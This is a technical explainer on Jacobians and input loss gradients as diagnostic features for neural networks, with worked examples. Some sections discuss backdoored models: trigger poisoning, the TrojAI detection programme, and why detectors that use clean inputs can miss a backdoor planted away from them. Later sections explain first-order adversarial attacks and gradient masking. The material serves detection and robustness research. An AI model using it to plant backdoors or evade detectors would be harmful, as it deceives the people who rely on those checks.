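# Jacobians and input gradients as diagnostic features for neural networks

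## Logits, losses and derivatives with respect to inputs

A neural network that sorts images or texts into classes is a differentiable function, so its derivatives with respect to the input predict how a small change to the input will change the output scores. These derivatives form a matrix, the input-output Jacobian. The derivative of the loss (the error measure that training minimises) with respect to the input is a vector, the loss gradient. Drucker and LeCun penalised large loss gradients during training in 1991, as *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) recounts, and several groups later rediscovered the idea without knowing of their work. For diagnosis, one instead computes the derivatives after training and uses them to draw a conclusion about the network or the input.

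### From input to loss

A classifier takes d numbers and returns K numbers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and for a choice among ten classes K is 10. The K outputs are the logits, raw scores of any sign and size, and the class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

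The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class.

Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities and the loss don't change.

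The word "output" can therefore mean the logits or the probabilities, and their derivatives differ. At logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first probability rises at a rate of about 0.22 per unit of its own logit. At logits of 20, 10 and 0, the rate is about 0.00005, because the probability is very close to 1. When a network is very confident, its probabilities barely change with the input, even where its logits respond strongly. Varga and colleagues compared training penalties on the two kinds of Jacobian and found that the logit version worked better for their tasks, which they attributed to the softmax making gradients smaller. The input-output Jacobian, J, is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the input. It has K rows, one per logit, and d columns, one per input number.

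### Which derivative?

A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes as an input changes. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) uses the function y = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ as a running example. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, y is 11.652 and its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + 5 = 5.5. If x₁ increases by 0.01, the predicted rise in y is 0.055 and the actual rise is 0.05499. If x₁ increases by 1, the predicted rise is 5.5 and the actual rise is 5.41. The prediction is exact only for vanishingly small steps, and the range of steps over which it remains useful depends on the function.

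A network's loss depends on both the input and the weights (also called parameters), and one can differentiate it with respect to either. For example, a network might multiply its input x by a single weight w and have the loss ½(wx − y)², half the squared error, where y is now the target. If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the network outputs 6, so the error is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is the error times the input, which is 2. The derivative with respect to the input is the error times the weight, which is 3.

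The 2 is the weight gradient, which training uses to adjust w so that this example fits better. The 3 is the loss gradient, which describes how the loss of a fixed network would change if the example were slightly different. The two vectors generally have different numbers of entries, because a loss gradient has d entries however large the network is, while a weight gradient has one per parameter, which can mean billions.

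Many papers write "gradient" without saying what the derivative is taken with respect to, and this has caused at least one plain error. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, a score for spotting inputs unlike the training data. Their abstract mentions "gradients" and "gradient space" without naming the variable. In the method section they differentiate with respect to the parameters, and their main results use only the weights of the last layer. Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), reviewing earlier work in *GradOrth*, wrongly described GradNorm as measuring "the norm of gradients with respect to the network's input". The error probably did no harm to their own comparison, since they ran GradNorm from the original code, but anyone relying on the description would mistake GradNorm for evidence about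 input derivatives. The related-work section of *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) moves from "gradients with respect to inputs" in one sentence to GradNorm's "gradients of the log-likelihood" in the next, without naming the variable for GradNorm.

Other detectors do take gradients with respect to the input. ODIN, a common baseline in the same literature, uses such a gradient to change each image slightly before scoring it, though the score itself still comes from the softmax output. It is therefore worth checking the formula behind any result in this area to see which variable the derivative is taken with respect to.

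### One pass backward, one pass forward

Automatic differentiation computes derivatives to machine precision without an extra run of the network for each input number. A program is a chain of elementary operations such as additions, products and logarithms, each with a known derivative. Automatic differentiation uses the chain rule to combine the numerical values of these derivatives as the program runs. The more obvious method is to change one input number slightly, run the network again and compare the outputs. This takes at least one extra run per input number, and its accuracy depends on the size of the change. A large change gives an error because the function curves, and a tiny one makes the rounding error too large relative to the difference in outputs.

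The combining can go in either direction. Forward mode computes a rate of change alongside every intermediate value. In the running example, x₁ starts with a rate of 1 and x₂ with a rate of 0. The logarithm then has rate 1/2, the product has rate 5, the sine has rate 0, and the total is 5.5. The starting rates can be any list of d numbers, which amounts to a direction in input space, and one pass computes J times that direction. This is the Jacobian-vector product, which *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) describes as how the output changes when the input is perturbed slightly in that direction. The software never has to build J to compute it.

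Reverse mode first runs the program normally and stores the intermediate values. It then works backward from one output, computing how sensitive that output is to each intermediate value. In the example, x₂ affects the result through both the product and the sine, and the two contributions add up to 2 − cos 5, or about 1.72. The same backward pass also gives the derivative for x₁, 5.5. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, is reverse mode applied to the loss. Training uses only the gradient with respect to the weights, but Baydin and colleagues point out that the same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the inputs.

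To get a row of J instead, one starts the backward pass from a single logit. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for this kind of computation, reverse mode builds the matrix one row at a time and forward mode builds it one column at a time. The backward pass can also start from a weighted sum of logits. Because differentiation is linear, the pass then returns the same weighted sum of the rows. Varga and colleagues use this to avoid computing the whole matrix.

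For the image classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits, the bill looks like this:

| Quantity | Entries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 3,072 | one backward pass |
| One row of J | 3,072 | one backward pass |
| J times a chosen direction | 10 | one forward-mode pass |
| All of J | 30,720 | ten backward passes, or 3,072 forward-mode passes |

Each pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, typically two to three times and always less than six, according to Baydin and colleagues. They also timed the gradient of a physics formula with 50 variables and one output. Reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, forward mode nearly eight times as long, and numerical differencing nearly 29 times as long. Reverse mode needs more memory, however, because it has to keep intermediate values until the backward pass uses them. According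 to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the amounts of computation that forward and reverse mode need for a full Jacobian become similar as the number of outputs grows. This matters for language models, which have one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

### Judging an input, judging a model

A diagnostic feature is a number computed from a model in order to classify either the model or its input. It can be computed without derivatives. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), for example, uses the highest softmax probability. Candidates that do use derivatives include the norm of the loss gradient and the average of a row of J.

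When the task is to judge an input, the model is assumed to be reliable. The standard case is detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles still returns ten logits for a photograph of a house number, and the highest one still gives a predicted class. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) lists new classes, corrupted data and different domains as the usual sources of such inputs. It also defines the ideal detection score as the input's probability under the distribution of foreign inputs divided by its probability under the training distribution. No other score catches more foreign inputs at the same false-alarm rate. This ratio does not depend on the network, and in practice both distributions are unknown. A derivative-based feature is a substitute that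 works to the extent that it happens to follow the ratio.

To judge a suspect model, a defender uses trusted inputs. The main case is a model with a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give the well-known example of a traffic-sign classifier that works normally until someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, which it then reports as a speed limit. The trigger here is the sticker, but in a language model it can be a phrase. Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by adding triggered examples with false labels to the training data. The defender usually doesn't know the trigger and so has only clean inputs, such as stop signs without the sticker.

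Judging an input and judging a model require different reference data. To judge an input, one compares its feature with the same feature on ordinary inputs to the same model, which are easy to obtain. To judge a model, one can train a meta-classifier, a classifier whose examples are whole models. Xu and colleagues train many small models with and without backdoors, extract features from each, and fit the meta-classifier to the results, so each example requires training a model. The evaluators for TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Competitors received 1,000 models to learn from in the first image round and 12 in a 2024 language-model round.

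In a mixed case, neither the input nor the model is trusted. Xu and colleagues use "input-level detection" to mean deciding whether an input will trigger a trojan in a suspect model. Although the term sounds like out-of-distribution detection, features used for that task may not carry over if they depend on the model being trustworthy.

It is also hard to judge whether a model has a backdoor because a backdoor is defined by how the model was made, and a detector has only the finished model. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a network that consistently mistakes one class for another may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool an ordinary network, also look much like trojan triggers from outside. The evaluators tried to keep these cases distinct by making their models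 as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but the confusion persisted.

### Scoring a detector

Most experiments on both tasks report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC or ROC-AUC). It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC well below 0.5 means the feature carries information, but positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

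TrojAI at first ranked competitors by cross-entropy, treating each detector's output as a probability that the model had a trojan. The early detectors were often right but badly calibrated, and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so teams spent their time adjusting and clipping probabilities. The organisers eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

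The AUC also does not depend on how common the positives are, which can be misleading. If a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones at some threshold, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the test models have backdoors. When one model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about 15% are correct, although the AUC is the same.

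## The input-output Jacobian as a local linear map

Together, the entries of J predict how the logits respond when several input numbers change at once. If e is a list of d small changes, one per input number, then

z(x + e) ≈ z(x) + Je

When the input x changes by a small vector e, logit k changes by about Jₖ₁e₁ + Jₖ₂e₂ + …, where Jₖᵢ is the i-th entry in row k of J. The derivatives depend on x, so a network has a separate Jacobian at every input.

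A network with four inputs and three logits is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that at some input its Jacobian is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the inputs be the pixel brightnesses of a two-by-two image, with x₁ and x₂ in the top row and x₃ and x₄ in the bottom row. The first logit responds only to the top-left pixel and rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. The second rises when the top row brightens and falls when the bottom row does, so brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change it. The third responds only to total brightness.

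If x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₃ by 0.2, the predicted changes in the three logits are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, so the first logit may depend on the other three pixels at other inputs, even though their entries in the first row are zero here.

### A product of layer matrices

A fully connected network alternates two steps. It multiplies its current numbers by a weight matrix and adds constants (biases), and then it applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with three weight matrices is

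J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation function at the current input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so D zeroes out the neurons that are off. The biases don't appear in the product, but they help determine which neurons are on. With a single linear layer there is no D, and J is the weight matrix, as Varga and colleagues point out.

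The example matrix can come from a network with three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄)

The logits are 2h₁, h₂ − h₃ and h₂ + h₃. When all four pixels equal 1, the hidden values are 0.5, 2 and 2, and the logits are 1, 0 and 4. All three neurons are on, so D is the identity matrix, and the product of the two weight matrices is the J in the table.

The shape of J doesn't depend on the number or width of the network's hidden layers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, list this as an advantage because it allows comparison between networks with different architectures. They also note that reordering the hidden neurons leaves J unchanged. More generally, two networks that compute the same function have the same J, whatever their weights.

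### Inside a linear region and beyond it

While the on-off pattern of a ReLU network stays fixed, the whole network is one matrix multiplication plus a constant. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives this from the layer equations. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, a convex shape with flat sides. Inside a region, J is constant and the first-order formula is exact. On a boundary, some neuron's input is exactly zero and J is undefined, as *LipBaB* (2021) notes, so software has to pick a value for that neuron's slope. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such boundaries, and their J changes continuously.

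In the example, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.6 keeps all three neurons on, and J predicts the new logits exactly. Lowering it to 0.2 turns the first neuron off. The original J predicts a first logit of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, but the actual value is 0. At this new input, the first row of J is all zeros and the other two rows are unchanged.

The distance from an input to a neuron's boundary is the absolute value of the neuron's pre-activation divided by the length of that pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the nearest boundary. In the example, the three distances are 0.5, 1.41 and 1.41, so J is valid for any input change shorter than 0.5.

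Real regions are much smaller. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Each of the 10,000 test images was in a different region, and the median distance to a boundary was 0.0006. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255 is a step of 0.0039, more than six times that distance. A training penalty to widen the regions raised the median to only 0.0092, at the same accuracy of 98%.

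Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the typical distance from an input to the nearest region boundary in networks trained on MNIST. It stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N from the start of training to the end, where N is the number of neurons. For three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, that is 0.002 to 0.008. A line through input space crossed roughly N regions, far fewer than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially.

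J can still be a useful approximation outside its region, even when regions are small. Crossing one boundary normally switches one neuron, which adds or removes that neuron's contribution to J. This contribution may be a small part of J in a wide network, but in the example, the switch removes a whole row. J computed at one input is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate in the next region, let alone in distant ones.

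The Jacobian on one set of inputs does not determine how the network behaves elsewhere. Suppose we add a fourth neuron, h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − 3), to the example and add 1,000 × h₄ to the first logit. For any input with x₄ below 3, the old and new networks have the same logits and the same Jacobian. At x₄ = 3.1, their first logits differ by 100. No statistic of J computed only on inputs with x₄ below 3 can distinguish the two networks. A backdoor detector that uses clean inputs can therefore work only if planting the backdoor also changed the network's behaviour on or near those inputs.

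Varga and colleagues considered a similar objection to penalising gradients at the training points, that a network could be flat at those points and steep between them. In their experiments on real and synthetic tasks, ordinary training did not produce such networks. That is somewhat reassuring for networks that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker who adds triggered examples to the training data pushes training towards a sharp change away from the clean inputs.

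### Random noise and the Frobenius norm

The most common single number for the size of J is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It has a direct interpretation in terms of noise. Suppose that each input number receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s². Logit k then changes by Jₖ₁e₁ + Jₖ₂e₂ + …, and squaring this sum gives products of pairs of noise terms. The product of two different noise terms averages zero because they are independent. The square of a single term averages s². The expected squared change in logit k is therefore s² times the sum of the squared entries in row k. Adding up the rows gives

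E‖Je‖² = s² × (sum of all squared entries of J) = s²‖J‖²

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. Each row of the example has squared entries that add up to 4, so the total is 12 and the norm is 3.46. With s = 0.1, the expected squared change is 0.12 in total, and each logit varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Gaussian shape plays no part in this. The derivation only needs noise terms that have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another.

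Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give the same derivation for the Jacobian of the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to training with a squared-error loss, where adding noise of standard deviation s to the inputs has approximately the same effect on average as adding s²‖J‖² to the loss. They write that the approximation error is exactly zero for piecewise-linear networks, but that requires the noise never to cross a boundary, and Gaussian noise can cross one because it has no maximum size. For a 784-pixel image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has a typical length of 0.28, hundreds of times the median distance that Lee and colleagues measured. The formula is a reasonable estimate if the Jacobians in the surrounding regions have similar norms, which one can check by adding noise and measuring the change.

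The Frobenius norm can also be estimated without computing the whole matrix. Varga and colleagues prove that the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the logits has squared length ‖J‖² on average, if the weights are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example, if a coin toss sets each logit's weight to +1 or −1, the squared length is 20, 12, 12 or 4 with equal probability, which averages to 12. One backward pass gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of ‖J‖², and averaging several passes reduces the noise.

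### The most and least sensitive directions

Noise spreads a change over all directions, but some directions matter more than others. Consider every change e of length 1. These changes form a sphere in input space, and J turns the sphere into an ellipsoid in logit space. The singular values of J are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, so each one is the factor by which J stretches a particular direction. For the example:

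| Input direction | Stretch | Change in the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.38, 0, 0) | 2.61 | 1.85, 1.31, 1.31 |
| (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 2.00 | 0, −1.41, 1.41 |
| (0.38, −0.92, 0, 0) | 1.08 | 0.77, −0.54, −0.54 |
| (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The most sensitive direction mainly changes the top-left pixel and, to a lesser extent, its neighbour. No change of length 1 can move the logits further than 2.61, the spectral norm of J. In the least sensitive direction, one bottom pixel brightens while the other darkens by the same amount, and the logits do not change.

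The squares of the singular values sum to the squared Frobenius norm, which here is 6.83 + 4 + 1.17 = 12. A random direction therefore has a root-mean-square stretch of √(12/4) ≈ 1.73. If one direction accounted for the whole 12, the largest stretch would be 3.46, but the root-mean-square response to random noise would be the same. The Frobenius norm therefore measures average sensitivity, and finding the worst case requires the singular values.

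J has at most K non-zero singular values when K is smaller than d. An image classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits therefore has at least 3,062 independent input directions in which the logits don't change to first order. This follows from the shape of the matrix and isn't evidence that the classifier is robust.

One can also use J to measure distances between nearby inputs by how far apart their logits are. The squared distance for a change e is

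‖Je‖² = eᵀ(JᵀJ)e

so the d-by-d matrix JᵀJ acts as a local metric on the inputs. In the example the squared distance is 4e₁² + 2(e₁ + e₂)² + 2(e₃ + e₄)². Two images that differ by the same amount in pixels may be far apart or at zero distance under this metric. JᵀJ doesn't record which logit responded, since swapping rows of J leaves it the same. It also counts equal shifts of all the logits, which the softmax ignores.

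### Units of inputs and logits

The entries of J depend on the units of the inputs. Image files usually store brightness as an integer from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 before running the network. After the division, a step of 1 spans the full range from black to white, so every derivative is 255 times as large as it is per grey level. If two copies of a classifier differ only in whether the division happens before the network or inside its first layer, they make identical predictions, but the entries of their Jacobians differ by a factor of 255 and the squared Frobenius norms by a factor of 65,025.

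Dividing different inputs by different numbers, as software does when it standardises each colour channel, multiplies the columns of J by different factors, which can change the most sensitive direction. In the example, doubling the numbers that represent x₁ halves the first column from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 0.5, 0.5). The largest singular value is now 2, and its direction changes from mainly the top-left pixel to the two bottom pixels together. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) derives the general formula and warns that the size of an input gradient is hard to interpret unless one first specifies the input space.

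Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies J by 10. The highest logit remains the highest, so the predicted classes don't change, but the probabilities become more extreme. A comparison of two models has to fix the scales of both the inputs and the logits. For example, one could differentiate both models with respect to the same raw pixels and divide each model's logits by their standard deviation over a shared set of clean inputs. One could also use a ratio, such as the largest singular value divided by the Frobenius norm, which is 0.75 in the example. Multiplying all the inputs or all the logits by a single factor doesn't change such a ratio, but the ratio discards the overall size of J and doesn't correct for channels with different scales.

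Doubling the weights and biases going into a ReLU layer and halving the weights coming out of it does not change the function the network computes, so J stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that this kind of rescaling does change the weight gradient. Input derivatives therefore have a practical advantage for comparing models from different sources.

### Jacobians before training

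Training usually starts from random weights, so a random network's Jacobian is the baseline for judging what training changed. Each entry of J averages zero over random networks, because reversing the signs of all the output weights gives an equally likely network whose Jacobian is −J. The size of J depends on the network's depth and the variance of its weights.

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) analysed very wide networks with N neurons in every layer. It omitted the final step to K logits, which makes J square. Let the weights have variance v/N. In a ReLU network about half the neurons are off, so each layer multiplies the mean squared singular value by v/2. After 50 layers, this value is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, for v = 1.8 and 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, for v = 2.2. It stays at 1 only if v = 2. *On the Stability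 of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to networks with weakly correlated weights and to pruned networks, which have had many of their weights removed. A pruned network has the same Jacobian norm as the standard one only after suitable rescaling.

Even when the mean is 1, the singular values can be very unequal. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) multiplied many random Gaussian matrices together, which gives the Jacobian of a deep network without activation functions. The product preserved the length of a typical vector on average, but it greatly stretched a few directions and shrank nearly all the others. A product of random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, had every singular value equal to 1. They introduced the term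 dynamical isometry for having as many singular values as possible close to a common constant of moderate size.

Plain ReLU networks can't achieve dynamical isometry at large depth, according to Pennington and colleagues. With Gaussian weights and v = 2, the square of the largest singular value is about 5.4 times the number of layers. At 100 layers the largest singular value is therefore about 23, although the mean squared singular value is 1. Orthogonal weights reduce the largest singular value only to about 16. (Their discussion section says that the largest singular value itself grows linearly with depth, and Dadoun and colleagues repeat this, but the derivation gives linear growth for its square.) Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, can come close to isometry if the weights are orthogonal and small enough to keep most neurons in the nearly linear part of the curve.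 Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, can achieve isometry with any activation function, as *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) shows.

These differences affect training. Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, after setting each network's mean squared singular value to 1. The tanh network closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. Isometry present at the start lasted for some time into training.

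Training can also make the singular values more unequal. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simplified random network, with randomly chosen neurons switched off, the ratio between each singular value and the next grows without limit as layers are added. They then trained a ten-layer version on MNIST, keeping the on-off pattern fixed, and the singular values split into two clusters. This fits the view that a few directions come to dominate a trained network, although an ordinary ReLU network, unlike theirs, can change its on-off pattern during training.

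A deep random network can also have a Jacobian with a few dominant directions, so such a Jacobian is not in itself evidence of what a network has learned. The natural control is an untrained network with the same architecture and initialisation method. One such network may not be enough. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved that in random ReLU networks the variance of the squared entries of J grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. This sum is 0.2 for twenty layers of 100 neurons and 2 for twenty layers of ten, so deep and narrow networks need many more random controls.

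The smallest singular values are also unreliable for numerical reasons. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) reports that, in experiments on deep networks with sine activations, Gaussian weights spread the singular values so widely that the smallest ones reached the limit of machine precision, where rounding error dominates. With orthogonal weights, the spread stayed under control at every depth.

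## The loss gradient and what it leaves out of the Jacobian

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J. To find the weights, write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits. If the label is class c, the loss is

−ln p_c = −z_c + ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The derivative of the last term with respect to logit k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is pₖ. The first term adds −1 if k is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is therefore pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule,

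loss gradient = Jᵀ(p − y)

Varga and colleagues prove this formula and describe the loss gradient as a projection of the logit Jacobian.

Take the example matrix with rows (2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding constants to the logits in the last layer can produce any probabilities without changing J, so suppose p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the label is class 1. The weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first entry of the loss gradient is −0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.3. The whole vector is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1), so brightening the top-left pixel lowers the loss and brightening its neighbour raises it.

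The weights always add up to zero, because both the probabilities and the label entries add up to 1. The same gradient can therefore be written with differences between rows:

p₂(row 2 − row 1) + p₃(row 3 − row 1) = 0.2 × (−1, 1, −1, −1) + 0.1 × (−1, 1, 1, 1)

Any component shared by all rows of J cancels in the loss gradient, and the weights on the differences between rows add up to only 1 − p₁. These two facts explain most of what the loss gradient leaves out of J.

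### Adversarial examples to first order

When the input changes by a small vector e, the loss changes by about the dot product of the loss gradient and e. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To first order, the attacker raises the loss most by changing every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The predicted rise in the loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. In the example that sum is 0.8, so ε = 0.1 gives a predicted rise of 0.08. The actual rise is 0.094 because the loss is a curved function of the logits, although the logits change exactly linearly with this step.

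*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general rule. If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of e instead of to each pixel, the change that raises the loss most points along the loss gradient, and the loss rises by the limit times the gradient's length.

This account also explains why tiny changes can fool a network that tolerates random noise of the same size. The effects of random changes partly cancel, while an attacker's changes all push the loss in the same direction. If the gradient's d entries are equal in size, the attacker's change has √d times the typical effect of a change with random signs, or about 55 times for an image with 3,072 numbers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of randomly initialised networks, the sum of the absolute values of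 the gradient's entries grows as √d, almost regardless of the architecture. They found the same growth after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. The first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes many small steps of this kind and recomputes the loss gradient after each one. It fails if the gradient is zero, even when a damaging change exists nearby.

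### Small gradients from confidence

If the example network becomes more confident, with p = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), while J and the label stay the same, the weights become −0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, and the loss gradient shrinks to (−0.002, 0.002, 0, 0). Its length falls from 0.45 to 0.003, although the logits respond to the input exactly as before. This effect is called saturation. In general, the length of the loss gradient is at most 1 − p_c times the length of the largest difference between the labelled row of J and any other row. A small loss gradient may therefore result from the network's confidence in the label, even when the logits are sensitive to the input.

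High confidence can reflect a real safety margin, because the other logits are further below the top one, but it can also come from the scale of the logits alone. At the first set of probabilities, changing every pixel by 0.31 in the right directions is enough to make the logits of classes 1 and 2 equal. The same change is still enough if we multiply all the logits by 10, because the gap between the two logits and the entries of J both grow tenfold. The loss gradient's length, however, falls from 0.45 to 0.00007.

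In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

The exact zeros come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the labelled class's probability rounds to 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, and the weight on the labelled row becomes zero. The other probabilities underflow to zero only at a lead of about 103. Between those leads, the computed gradient is nonzero but wrong, because it includes the other rows but omits the labelled one.

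Networks without any defence can also saturate completely. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They tested 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the networks classified correctly. A 20-layer residual network trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles had a loss gradient of exactly zero on all 1,000. When the training data also included ambiguous marks, the gradient was zero on 179. A linear classifier had no zero gradients in either case. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, all earlier examples of such misleading gradients came from networks with deliberate defences.

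A network can have a very small loss gradient at an image and still be vulnerable to attack there. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used PGD to attack an ordinary 50-layer residual network on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images. The absolute values of the loss gradient added up to 0.03 on average for those images, against 3,021 for the rest. But AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, including on the images where PGD had failed.

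Small loss gradients can also indicate real robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a vision transformer on only unmodified images, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.6%, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 56.1% after training on adversarial examples. The penalty worked poorly in a ReLU network, where gradients jump at region boundaries, and much better after they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function.

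Differences in confidence also complicate comparisons between models. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on adversarial examples had lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between the top two logits than ordinary networks. On correctly classified images, lower confidence makes the loss gradient larger relative to J. Two models' loss gradients can therefore differ by much more or much less than their Jacobians do.

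### The choice of label

The loss gradient depends on the label, and nothing requires the label to be the true one. For the example matrix:

| Label | Loss gradient at p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Length | Length at p = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Class 2 | (0.7, −0.7, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| Class 3 | (0.7, −0.7, −1.1, −1.1) | 1.84 | 2.00 |
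| Uniform, ⅓ each | (0.37, −0.37, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.54 | 0.94 |

As the model becomes more confident in class 1, the loss gradient shrinks if the label is class 1 and grows if it is either of the other two classes.

When the loss is computed with the true label, its gradient is tiny on inputs that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and it can be large on inputs that the network gets wrong. Someone monitoring a deployed network usually doesn't know the true label and may use the predicted class instead. The gradient is then small for every confident prediction, including mistakes that could have a large gradient with the true label.

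A uniform label assigns the same target probability to every class. Its weights are zero when the network is completely undecided and largest when it is certain, the opposite of when the predicted class is the label. Some detectors of unusual inputs use a uniform label for this reason.

Attackers also choose a label, either raising the loss for the true class to cause any mistake or lowering the loss for a target class to cause a particular one. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) analyses these cases separately and shows that defensive distillation, a training method intended to block adversarial examples, can shrink or eliminate the gradient for the true class. By the formula above, the gradient for a wrong target class doesn't vanish in the same way.

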